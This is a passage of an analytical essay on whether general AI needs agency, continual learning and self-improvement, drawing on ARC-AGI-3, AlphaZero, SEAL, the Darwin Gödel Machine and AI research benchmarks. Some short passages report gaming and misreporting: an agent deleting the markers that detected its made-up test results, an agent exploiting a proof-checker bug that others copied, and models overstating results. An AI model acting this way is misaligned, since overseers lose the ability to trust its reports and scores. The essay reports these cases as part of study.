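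The theorem concerns safety, so it gives no reason to expect the Predictor to be highly capable. A separate argument about accuracy assumes ever more data and computing power and relies partly on untested premises. The paper also states what converting raw text into records must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's research page describes experiments on existing language models but mentions no released Scientist AI. The claim that a system without goals can be generally intelligent therefore still rests on theory.

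### Putting the predictor in a loop

The main objection is that a good predictor is only a short program away from being an agent. Given a goal, the program would repeat four steps:

1. Ask the predictor which actions might help to reach the goal.
2. Ask how likely the goal is after each action.
3. Carry out the most promising one.
4. Add the result to the next question and start again.

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent this way. Bengio now wants to do so deliberately, with safeguards, and in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours he described using the same mathematics to build an agent on top of the predictor. Wiblin, the interviewer, notes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that people want agents. Critics still doubt that the approach would be sound in practice or ready in time.

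If the loop works, non-agentic general intelligence may not stay non-agentic for long, since anyone with access to the predictor can add the four steps. But the ease of adding them also counts against the view that agency is a missing cognitive ability. The loop added a goal, a way to act and a record of what happened. It didn't change the predictor, which must already have had the difficult abilities. Listing agency beside memory and reasoning would treat a few lines of code as comparable to abilities that took extensive training.

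The first two steps require a predictor that is already very capable. With ten possible actions at each of 20 stages, there are 10²⁰ plans, far too many to ask about one by one, so the predictor has to suggest good plans itself, perhaps by predicting what an expert would try. A competent agent therefore needs the ability to plan, but a system can have that ability and use it only to answer questions.

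The second step needs predictions about causes. Suppose a hospital's records cover equal numbers of severe and mild cases, and its doctors give a drug mainly to the severe ones.

| Patients | Share given the drug | Die with the drug | Die without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Mild | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The drug helps both groups. Yet in the records 36.5% of treated patients die and only 15% of untreated ones, because most treated patients were severely ill to begin with. A loop that used those two figures would withhold the drug from everyone, and 35% of patients would die. If everyone got the drug, 22.5% would die. The loop needs a prediction of what would happen if the hospital gave the drug, which can differ from what happened to the patients who received it. LawZero's Predictor is meant to make such predictions.

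If the records don't show how ill each patient was, even a perfect predictor may be unable to tell whether the drug works. Someone would then have to run a trial. The need for a trial is a stronger reason to think that intelligence requires action than the loop itself, though doctors could run the trial and give the predictor the results. Bengio and colleagues similarly allow the scaffold to search databases and use other tools. The Predictor may use the results in its answers, but its training must never reward it for steering the world through its requests. The dispute is therefore about whether a system can become good at long tasks without training that rewards such steering.

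### The same model in different harnesses

Testing the same model with different surrounding software can show what that software contributes. Smart and Clowes argue in *Building AGI One Word at a Time* that language models already owe much of their success to loops outside the neural network. A model may miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because it processes text in chunks that are usually longer than a letter. If it can write a three-line program and read the output, it gets the right answer. They suggest that an AGI might be a specialist whose one task is building such aids for itself.

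In the strawberry example, the model has to be able to write a program and the harness has to be able to run it. Better tools do not always help. *NewtonBench* (Zheng et al., 2026) had AI agents try to discover scientific laws in interactive environments. Access to a code interpreter could make the more capable models perform worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for inferior solutions.

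This finding weakens the idea that agency is easy to add to a model. Connecting a model to an interpreter takes little code, but knowing when to keep exploring is a skill, and the stronger models did not reliably show it. However, the test covers one kind of task and one kind of tool, and a harness with a rule against stopping early might have removed the problem.

Even a large gain from a harness would be hard to interpret. The figures below are invented.

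| | Success without the harness | Success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| Newer model | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

The harness raises the newer model's score by 50 points but the older model's by only five, so most of the gain depends on something that changed between the models. Researchers who tested only the newer model would attribute the whole gain to the harness. To find out what changed, they would have to vary the model and the harness together and give every version the same amount of computing power. Otherwise, the harness may raise scores simply by allowing more attempts.

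### Two mathematical results from 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model made headway on about 9% of them.

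The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture took longer to prove. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* describes a research system that the startup Physical Superintelligence built around a non-public Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run.

The OpenAI release is strong evidence that a system can do original mathematics without managing a project over several days. People chose the problems, and the model mostly worked from one prompt. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof doesn't establish that the hardest problems need something closer to an agent, because the two cases differ in model, problem and computing budget as well as in harness. Nobody can tell from them whether the OpenAI model would have found the same proof from one prompt, or whether the Anthropic model needed three days.

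Repeated attempts could account for part of any difference. If a model had a 9.3% chance of solving any given problem per attempt, ten independent attempts would give it a 62% chance. The gain would be smaller in practice because problems vary in difficulty, but achieving it would still require no planning from one attempt to the next.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a system that cannot act, because a proof needs no measurements and the system can check each step by further reasoning. Diagnosing a faulty pump from a single prompt is much harder if the prompt leaves out a crucial reading, because the system cannot take that reading itself.

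### Is long reasoning already agency?

Even when a model answers a single prompt, it may first write pages of reasoning, trying one lemma and then another when the first fails. Smart and Clowes compare this with a person working on paper, where each written step guides the next. The model is choosing steps over time to reach an answer, which is much of what agency means.

The model gets no feedback from the world, so it can find a contradiction in its notes but can't find out that a pipe has rusted. By Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's measures, it might handle complex goals while having almost no power to change its surroundings. Running code is an intermediate case, because the output can differ from what the model predicted even though nothing outside the computer changes.

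LawZero's design shows how a system can reason at length without goals about the world. When the Predictor is asked how likely a conjecture is to be true, it can use another component, the Explainer, which proposes statements such as a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true and uses them to improve its estimate for the conjecture. Training favours explanations that make this estimate more accurate, regardless of what people later do with it.

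It is more useful to count reasoning as agency only when the system also acts on something outside itself and responds to the result. If any sequence of chosen steps counted, even long division would be agency, and the term would be as broad as it was when it included attention.

### An experiment that could decide it

The outstanding question is whether ability at long, open-ended tasks appears without training on action and feedback. Researchers could train one model only to predict recorded data. They could give a copy further training on the results of its own actions, and then put both in the same simple loop. These invented results show how the experiment could come out:

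| Training | If agency is a cheap addition | If it has to be learned by acting |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data only | 55% of long tasks | 10% of long tasks |
| Recorded data plus its own actions | 60% of long tasks | 60% of long tasks |

The first model would need extra training on recorded data to match the computing power that the second used for acting. The tasks should also require information that was not in either model's training, so that the models have to choose what to look for. Success at exam questions or self-contained proofs would not be enough.

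Today's leading agents don't provide a clear test, because developers commonly train them by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. When such an agent completes a freelance project, we can't tell how much of its success comes from prediction and how much from practice. A success for the first model would also need careful interpretation. Although the model wouldn't have acted itself, it would have learned from records of people acting, such as laboratory notebooks, repair manuals and programmers' logs, in which people tried something, saw what happened and tried again.

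## Is learning from experience the missing part?

A model stops learning from records of other people's attempts when its training ends. A model released in March can't use information about a file format invented in June, or about a correction that a user has made every morning since, unless software supplies it each time. Some researchers treat this as a practical nuisance, while others think that a system that no longer learns has many skills but lacks intelligence.

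### Chollet's definition

A developer can get high skill at almost any single task by building in the right knowledge or by supplying enough practice. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is therefore poor evidence of intelligence, and that researchers should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula gives each task this value:

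value = skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | how much of the solution the system contained before it met the task |
| Experience | how much useful information it received while learning |
| Generalisation difficulty | how much of the solution goes beyond what the practice cases reveal |

The full formula averages over many tasks and over the different courses of practice that could lead to the required skill. Chollet measures the three quantities by program length, much as Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of an environment, and divides each by the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If a learner has to see the same hint ten times before learning from it, the hint counts ten times as experience.

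Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a new card game, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The figures are invented.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Program with most of the strategy built in | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

All three play equally well, but the quick learner scores twice as high as the others because it needed less help.

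Nobody can compute these program lengths, so Chollet designed puzzles that need little prior knowledge or experience. Each puzzle in his ARC-AGI series has its own rule, shown through a few pairs of coloured grids, and relies only on ideas nearly everyone has, such as objects and symmetry. One entrant, CompressARC, trains a small network on a single puzzle with no earlier training. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solved roughly 20–34% of the first set and about 4% of the harder second set.

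It is much less clear what to put in the formula for a language model. Its training text counts as prior knowledge if we measure the finished model, but as experience if we measure the training procedure. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with the training procedure, because AIXI keeps revising its beliefs as observations arrive. A model that could no longer take in anything new would be like AIXI stopped at one moment.

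AIXI changes its beliefs as it learns, but never its rule for learning. A model with fixed weights can also change its predictions in response to observations, which it receives as text in its context window. Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't depend on where a system keeps what it learns, so fixed weights alone don't rule out intelligence.

### Silver, Sutton and Herd

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue more broadly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They suggest that a system trained on human writing from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that only interacting with the world could have corrected it.

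Silver and Sutton want agents to have one long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. These agents would act directly on their surroundings and learn from the measured results rather than from a person's opinion of a proposed action. They would also develop ways of reasoning that might not resemble human ones. For example, a health assistant could track someone's sleep and exercise for months and learn which advice worked.

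Their argument combines two separate requirements. A system should learn from the results of its own actions, which today's leading models already do during training, and it should keep learning after release. The frozen diagnostic system described earlier meets the first requirement but not the second.

Seth Herd's *Real AGI* includes continued learning in its definition of AGI; "Real" stands for "Reasoning, Reflective Entities with Autonomy and Learning". He argues that a fully general mind can think about anything with some success, so it has to learn as it goes about subjects that weren't in its training data. Herd also expects these capacities to strengthen one another. For example, a system that remembers the result of a long calculation doesn't need to repeat it, and one that has learned a good strategy reasons faster.

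Herd lists four kinds of learning in people and matches each to something a language model could have:

| In people | In a language-model system |
|---|---|
| Working memory | the context window |
| Gradual learning of facts and habits | changes to the weights from experience |
| Memory of particular events | a searchable store of text |
| Learning from reward | training on feedback during use |

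In 2024 he thought that engineers could add the missing kinds fairly easily. A commenter replied that the connections between such parts have to be learned, not written by hand, and would be the bottleneck.

Herd infers that a system needs lasting learning because it must handle new subjects. This doesn't necessarily follow, since a model can read about a new subject and reason about it in the same session. In a draft, he describes this as merely using a longer input to produce a better output. But if a model works out the rules of an unfamiliar game from its own moves and then plays well, it is hard to say what it has failed to learn, except that it won't remember how to play in later sessions.

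### What a fixed model can do with a notebook

Developers have several ways to carry knowledge forward, and none of them does everything that human memory does.

| Method | What it stores | How long it lasts | What it fails to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | the task so far, including the model's reasoning | until the session ends or software cuts old text | anything needed in the next session |
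| Notes and retrieval | facts, plans and past attempts, as text or code | until someone deletes them | skills that are hard to write down, and notes that a search misses |
| Weight updates during use | facts and habits, spread through the network | until later updates overwrite them | older skills that the update damages |
| Periodic retraining | whatever the developer collects | until a new model replaces this one | recent events, and private experience the developer never sees |

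Notes work well for facts but less well for judgement. An accountant's AI assistant can write down that a client's financial year ends in June and use that note for years. But if it writes down a thousand corrections to its judgement, at 100 words each, it must either read all 100,000 words before every task or pick out the few that apply. A person who has absorbed a thousand corrections usually applies them without recalling any of them individually.

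Changing the weights could give a model that sort of judgement, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys skill at an old one. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes three main remedies. Engineers can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, mix old examples in with the new ones, or add capacity for each new task and leave the existing part of the model unchanged. Most of these methods assume that someone tells the system when one task ends and the next begins, but an assistant at work gets no such signal when, say, a tax rule changes.

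*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) accepts that continual learning is a primary bottleneck to AGI, but is optimistic about building it from parts. It treats the model, its memory, its tools and its surroundings as one learner, and recommends training the harness and the model together. It also prioritizes a leading general model that keeps growing over one that repeatedly absorbs a single specialism. There is not yet a complete theory of how such a system would learn.

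### ARC-AGI-3

The best recent evidence on learning without weight changes comes from a set of 135 small computer games. As *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes, the player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a handful of keys or can click on a cell, and gets no instructions. The player has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score for each level depends on the number of actions compared with a human baseline:

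level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human baseline, and a level finished just within that limit gets 4%. Later levels count for more. The best score at the release in March 2026 was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6, so it can rarely have got past the opening levels.

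Nine months later, the leading models match or beat the human baseline under one set of conditions. The September results in the first row are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others are from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Keeps only notes it chooses to write | Also keeps its reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
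| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The weights are the same in both columns. In the right-hand column, software keeps the model's reasoning from move to move and condenses it when it gets long. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% with notes alone and 98.4% when its reasoning was kept. Much of what looked like an inability to learn was therefore a loss of memory between moves. Keeping the reasoning also made the model cost less to run, because it didn't have to work everything out again.

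OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown the effect with an older model. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when OpenAI switched on the two memory settings. This strongly supports the view that a fixed model can learn within a task. However, each game is new, the tested software carries notes through one game only, and people usually need no more than 20 minutes per game. The scores don't show whether a model that had played 50 games would be quicker at the next one.

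The comparison with people also needs care. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 members of the public, all ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, the published figures add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. Participants earned only $5 extra for each game they solved, so some may have given up early. The baseline for each level comes from the people who completed it, so a model that scores 100% is doing considerably better than a typical adult. *momom2's shortform* criticizes the original contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI as "basically p-hacking".

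It is less certain whether the skill carries over to other games. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, roughly four times the previous record, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what training data Anthropic used. Nobody has published the same comparison for the models that now score near 100%.

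Hand-built harnesses can transfer even worse. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Much of such a system's ability comes from the people who wrote the instructions. The Decoder reports that Chollet therefore rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its AVO agent system, which it presents as a general-purpose design, raised Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Showing that the system is general requires results from other kinds of work, because the Duke harness also did very well on the game it suited.

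### The AlphaGo loop

A system can also turn what it works out during a task into lasting skill, as DeepMind's Go programs did. AlphaGo Zero (2017) and its successor AlphaZero started with the rules and no human games. Given a position, their network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to look ahead, mostly at moves that seem promising.

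Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search tries 800 continuations, discovers that the first move loses a group of stones, and ends up spending 160, 600 and 40 of its trials on the three moves. Those counts become new targets of 20%, 75% and 5%. After the game, training adjusts the network in two ways:

1. It moves the network's probabilities towards the targets from the search.
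2. It moves the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result.

Next time, the network favours the second move at once, so the search can start from there and look further ahead. Better search produces better training targets, which improve the network and, in turn, later searches. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without any search, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had used search to beat the European champion. The network had learned much of what earlier programs had to calculate. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

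This loop changed the program's weights and used the rules of Go as the test. The program got better at Go positions that were not in its training, but not at other games. AlphaZero used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each.

The loop depends on the search being right more often than the network, and on the final score exposing its mistakes. Computer programs and formal proofs have similar checks, but business strategies and history essays don't, so a developer has to use a judge that can be fooled. In these invented cases, a model answers correctly half the time and trains on whatever the judge accepts.

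| Judge accepts | Correct answers among those accepted |
|---|---|
| all correct answers, 10% of wrong ones | 91% |
| half of each | 50% |
| half of correct answers, all wrong ones | 33% |

The model learns nothing from the second judge and gets worse with the third. A judge could behave like the third if wrong answers tended to be more confident and better written. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that current reasoning models can automate a field when the base model contains enough knowledge about it and an exact check is available. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, which would explain why progress came first in programming and mathematics.

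SOAR, a runner-up for an ARC Prize paper award in 2025, applies the loop to Chollet's puzzles. It writes candidate programs, tests them on a puzzle's examples, and updates its weights by training on the record of its own search. Even a failed program is useful for training, because it correctly solves a different puzzle, one whose answers are the program's outputs. The gains carried over to further puzzles of the same kind, and SOAR solved up to 52% of the first ARC-AGI set.

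### Models that edit their weights

SEAL, from Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT (2025), lets a language model write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A copy of the model trains on the edit and then answers questions without seeing the passage. If the answers improve, further training makes the model more likely to write similar edits.

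| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own unpractised notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by the larger GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes after SEAL's training | 47.0% |

Rereading the content barely helped the model, but restating it did. The model learned to write restatements that were about as useful as those of a much larger model. In a second experiment, a small model chose how to train itself on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It solved 72.5% of the test puzzles, compared with 20% before it had practised choosing and 0% when its weights were not changed. The researchers had selected puzzles that the small model could solve with the right settings, so these are not scores for the whole benchmark.

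The model's skill at writing good edits carried over to new passages. But it gradually got worse at recalling facts from earlier passages as it trained on later ones. People also wrote the questions used to judge which edits were useful. Outside the experiment, a model would have to judge for itself what was worth remembering.

### Agents that rewrite their code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), is the self-rewriting coding agent mentioned earlier. It changes the harness but not the model's weights. It can build on any agent in the archive, not just the best one, and it examines that agent's failures before making each change.

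After 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to produce several solutions and choose between them. The SWE-bench score reached 39% when the researchers kept the original agent in charge of all the changes, but only 23% when they removed the archive of earlier variants. Most of the gain therefore came from trying and keeping many variants, and about 11 of the 30 points depended on the improved agents making the changes.

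The new harness also helped other models, and changes found on Python tasks helped with other languages. This is real transfer, but all of it is within programming. The researchers supplied the benchmarks and the rule for choosing which agents to develop. In a separate trial, they asked for agents that would stop making up results for tests they had not run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect made-up results.

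A 2026 successor, *Hyperagents* by Zhang and colleagues, also lets the system edit the procedure that generates changes. The system added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked, and these additions helped when the researchers moved it to different kinds of task. That is better evidence of general self-improvement than a higher programming score, though people still chose the tasks and the measure of success.

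Another line of work in 2026 improves the notes without changing the weights or the code. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the ARC Prize's paper competition with a system that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search it with code. As before, the games are the test, and the history is useful only for the game that produced it.

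### Which kinds of self-improvement belong?

Learning within a task has the strongest case for being part of general intelligence. A system that can't adapt when something unexpected happens can handle only the situations its training prepared it for, and no set of stored skills covers every situation. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability directly, and the best systems now have it, at least in short games.

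Whether general intelligence requires lasting learning depends more on what the system is for. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Scoville and Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. He could still reason, hold a conversation and follow a problem as long as nothing distracted him. But he couldn't live independently, and no employer could have taught him a new profession. He was generally intelligent if the standard is reasoning well today, but severely impaired if it is learning a new job over several months. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage can be interpreted in the same two ways.

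Lasting learning is plausibly part of general intelligence, since the definition used here includes learning to perform well. This learning need not change the system's weights if notes let the system do next month what it learned to do today. People also store different kinds of learning in different places, since Molaison got better at tracing shapes in a mirror over several days without remembering that he had practised.

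The case that general intelligence requires redesigning oneself is much weaker. People do change their procedures, for example by keeping a diary or learning a way to check their sums, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes to its tools are more like this than like changes to the brain itself. But nobody chooses new rules for how their neurons strengthen connections, and people are the standard example of general intelligence. AIXI doesn't rewrite its learning rule either. Research on continual learning usually keeps the network's architecture and objective fixed and changes only the weights. A machine might reach general intelligence sooner by redesigning itself, but it could be generally intelligent without that ability.

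## Does going beyond human level require AI that improves AI?

People show that a mind can be general without redesigning itself, but nobody is superintelligent, so the human example can't show how a machine would become superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues describe four possible routes, which developers could pursue at the same time. Only one of these, recursive improvement, needs AI that does AI research.

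| Route | How it could lead past human level | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | more computing power and data, larger models, or more and faster copies | shortage of good data; cost of chips and energy; slow links between chips |
| New paradigms | a different architecture or way of learning | unpredictable breakthroughs; research that gets harder as a field matures |
| Collectives | many AGIs that divide up the work | coordination costs; errors that spread between agents; copies that may add little to one another |
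| Recursive improvement | AI research by AI | unreliable measures of success; research that gets harder; experiments and factories that take real time |

Scaling would also stall if large pretrained networks are the wrong kind of system. A deliberate slowdown after an accident or public backlash could hold back all four routes.

### Could the other routes be enough?

The simplest way to go beyond human level without a feedback loop is to run many copies of an AGI. Suppose a company can afford to run 1,000 systems, each as good as a human researcher. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same budget would pay for 16,000 systems after two years and about a million after five. They find it hard to deny that millions of such systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence,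 even if none was smarter than a person.

Running many copies of a model may add less capability than their number suggests. Human organisations benefit from people who know different things, and nobody yet knows how much many near-identical models gain from working together. Genewein and colleagues also point out that brute-force search fails even in chess, however much computing power it gets; chess programs improved by learning which moves to ignore.

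The fourfold fall in cost also depends on research. Better chips cut the cost by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and better algorithms account for the rest. With better chips alone, the company could run only about 7,600 systems after five years. Human researchers have kept algorithms improving for a decade, but the work tends to get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company with AI researchers could multiply their number by 18 in little more than a year, if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold annually. AI that improves AI is therefore the obvious remedy when the other routes slow down, though it is not necessary in principle.

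The answer also depends on how broadly one defines recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues include cases where an AI writes a proof or a software tool that later systems learn from, and cases where AI agents specialise and reinvest the resources they save. By that definition, an advanced AI could hardly avoid improving its successors. The dispute is about whether going beyond human level requires the narrower kind, in which AI designs better AI.

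That case depends on reliable tests of improvement. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference where one AI agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly copied the trick, though some tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that selected its next generation using scores from such a checker would get better at exploiting bugs.

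### The simplest feedback model

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that those computers can do. Each doubling of cumulative research effort yields r doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. The time between doublings then changes by a constant factor:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r − 1)

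If r is 0.5, one doubling of efficiency takes two doublings of cumulative effort, so each stage takes four times as much work as the one before. The researchers work twice as fast, so the stage takes twice as long as the previous one. If r is 2, each stage takes 1.41 times as much work, and at double the speed it takes about 30% less time than the previous one.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
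|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, while if r is below 1 the software keeps improving but the feedback fades. When r is 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 41 months, which is impossible, so something outside the model must limit the growth. Genewein and colleagues expect such growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve well before that point, though they don't know when.

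The model includes only the thinking part of research, so it leaves out one likely limit, the need to run experiments. If the computing power for experiments stays fixed, and doubling the number of AI researchers therefore raises useful effort by only 41% (half a doubling), the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. A loop with r at 1.5 would then slow down instead of accelerating. Better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which lowers the threshold again, but researchers also tend to need larger experiments as a field advances.

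Hardware takes longer to improve than software. A company can copy a program in seconds, but it can't build a chip factory that fast, and more thinking doesn't speed up chemical reactions. New chips from outside the feedback loop can keep progress fast even when r is below 1, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

### Losses, delays and other laboratories

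Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds these complications into a more general model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability raises research productivity |
| χ | the share of that benefit that survives testing and development and reaches the next system |
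| σ | how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises |

A small gain in research ability leads to larger gains in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect dies away if R is below 1. R equals the simple model's r when there are no losses or delays and efficiency feeds back in full.

If a is 0.3, σ is 0.2, and half of the benefit reaches the next system, R is 0.75. If the company then clears a testing backlog so that 80% of the benefit gets through, R rises to 1.2, although the AI is no more intelligent. The threshold therefore does not correspond to a particular level of ability. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or staff speeds up progress without changing R.

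The delay between generations limits how fast a loop can run, even when R is above 1. If a new generation takes six months and R is 1.5, a small lead can grow to at most 2.25 times its size in a year, however many researchers the company adds. With three-month generations, the limit is about five times.

The loop can also run out of improvements to find. Burtsev's example puts the limit of the current research paradigm at 1, AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8, with difficulty rising towards the limit. Adding an invented value of 5 for χ × a gives these results:

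| Ability | Difficulty (σ) | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 10 | 0.5 |

Here R falls below 1 at an ability of 0.6, so the loop amplifies gains at AGI but starts to damp them before superintelligence. Progress could continue more slowly, and a new paradigm could move the limit, so the routes may have to be combined.

Laboratories can also form a self-amplifying loop together. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research, tools and departing staff. Neither has a self-amplifying loop alone, but the pair has a combined R of 1.1, so studying one laboratory at a time would miss the loop.

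Burtsev offers these scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts. Applying the model to a real laboratory requires measuring how good AI is at research and how much of its work improves the next system.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence on research ability. It separated the choice of experiments from the programming: the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. The study used eight AI research tasks and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts also took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

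Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled about every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

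The tasks suited AI in some respects, because they had quick, reliable scores and people had already chosen the problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the baseline, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The best experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment.

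Models may be weaker at choosing which problem to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human agreement. The researchers' preferences are only a proxy for which project would turn out better.

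### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested invention more directly by asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. It reported that, after thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

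Kirgis and colleagues reached a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Their agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. The project's members had recorded their predictions before the runs (MINT Research, *Evaluations and Measurement*, 2026). Two questions are enough to reveal a weakness but too few to estimate how often agents would fail.

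Cost comparisons also favoured people on larger projects, at least with models from the first half of 2026. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 each. The best gained about 1.5%, and none was better value than a person at budgets above $3,300. Prime Intellect, an AI company, later gave agents an optimisation task without internet access. The agents varied widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but the company saw no fundamentally new method.

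A model can be excellent at choosing experiments and still fail to invent anything, because it chooses only among the options it already has. Suppose researchers know 100 training recipes, and the best cuts training time by 10%. A model that finds it in 20 tests is twice as efficient as an expert who needs 40, but that efficiency doesn't help the model find a better method that isn't on the list. Jaffe and Sherburn's main score has the same limit, because it measures how soon a model reaches the expert's best result but not how far the model surpasses it.

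Their classification of 540 final submissions fits this explanation. The weaker attempts mostly adjusted existing recipes, while the better ones more often combined or modified published techniques. None of the submissions contained a structural component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so a lack of invention in 40 hours of computing doesn't distinguish the models from good researchers.

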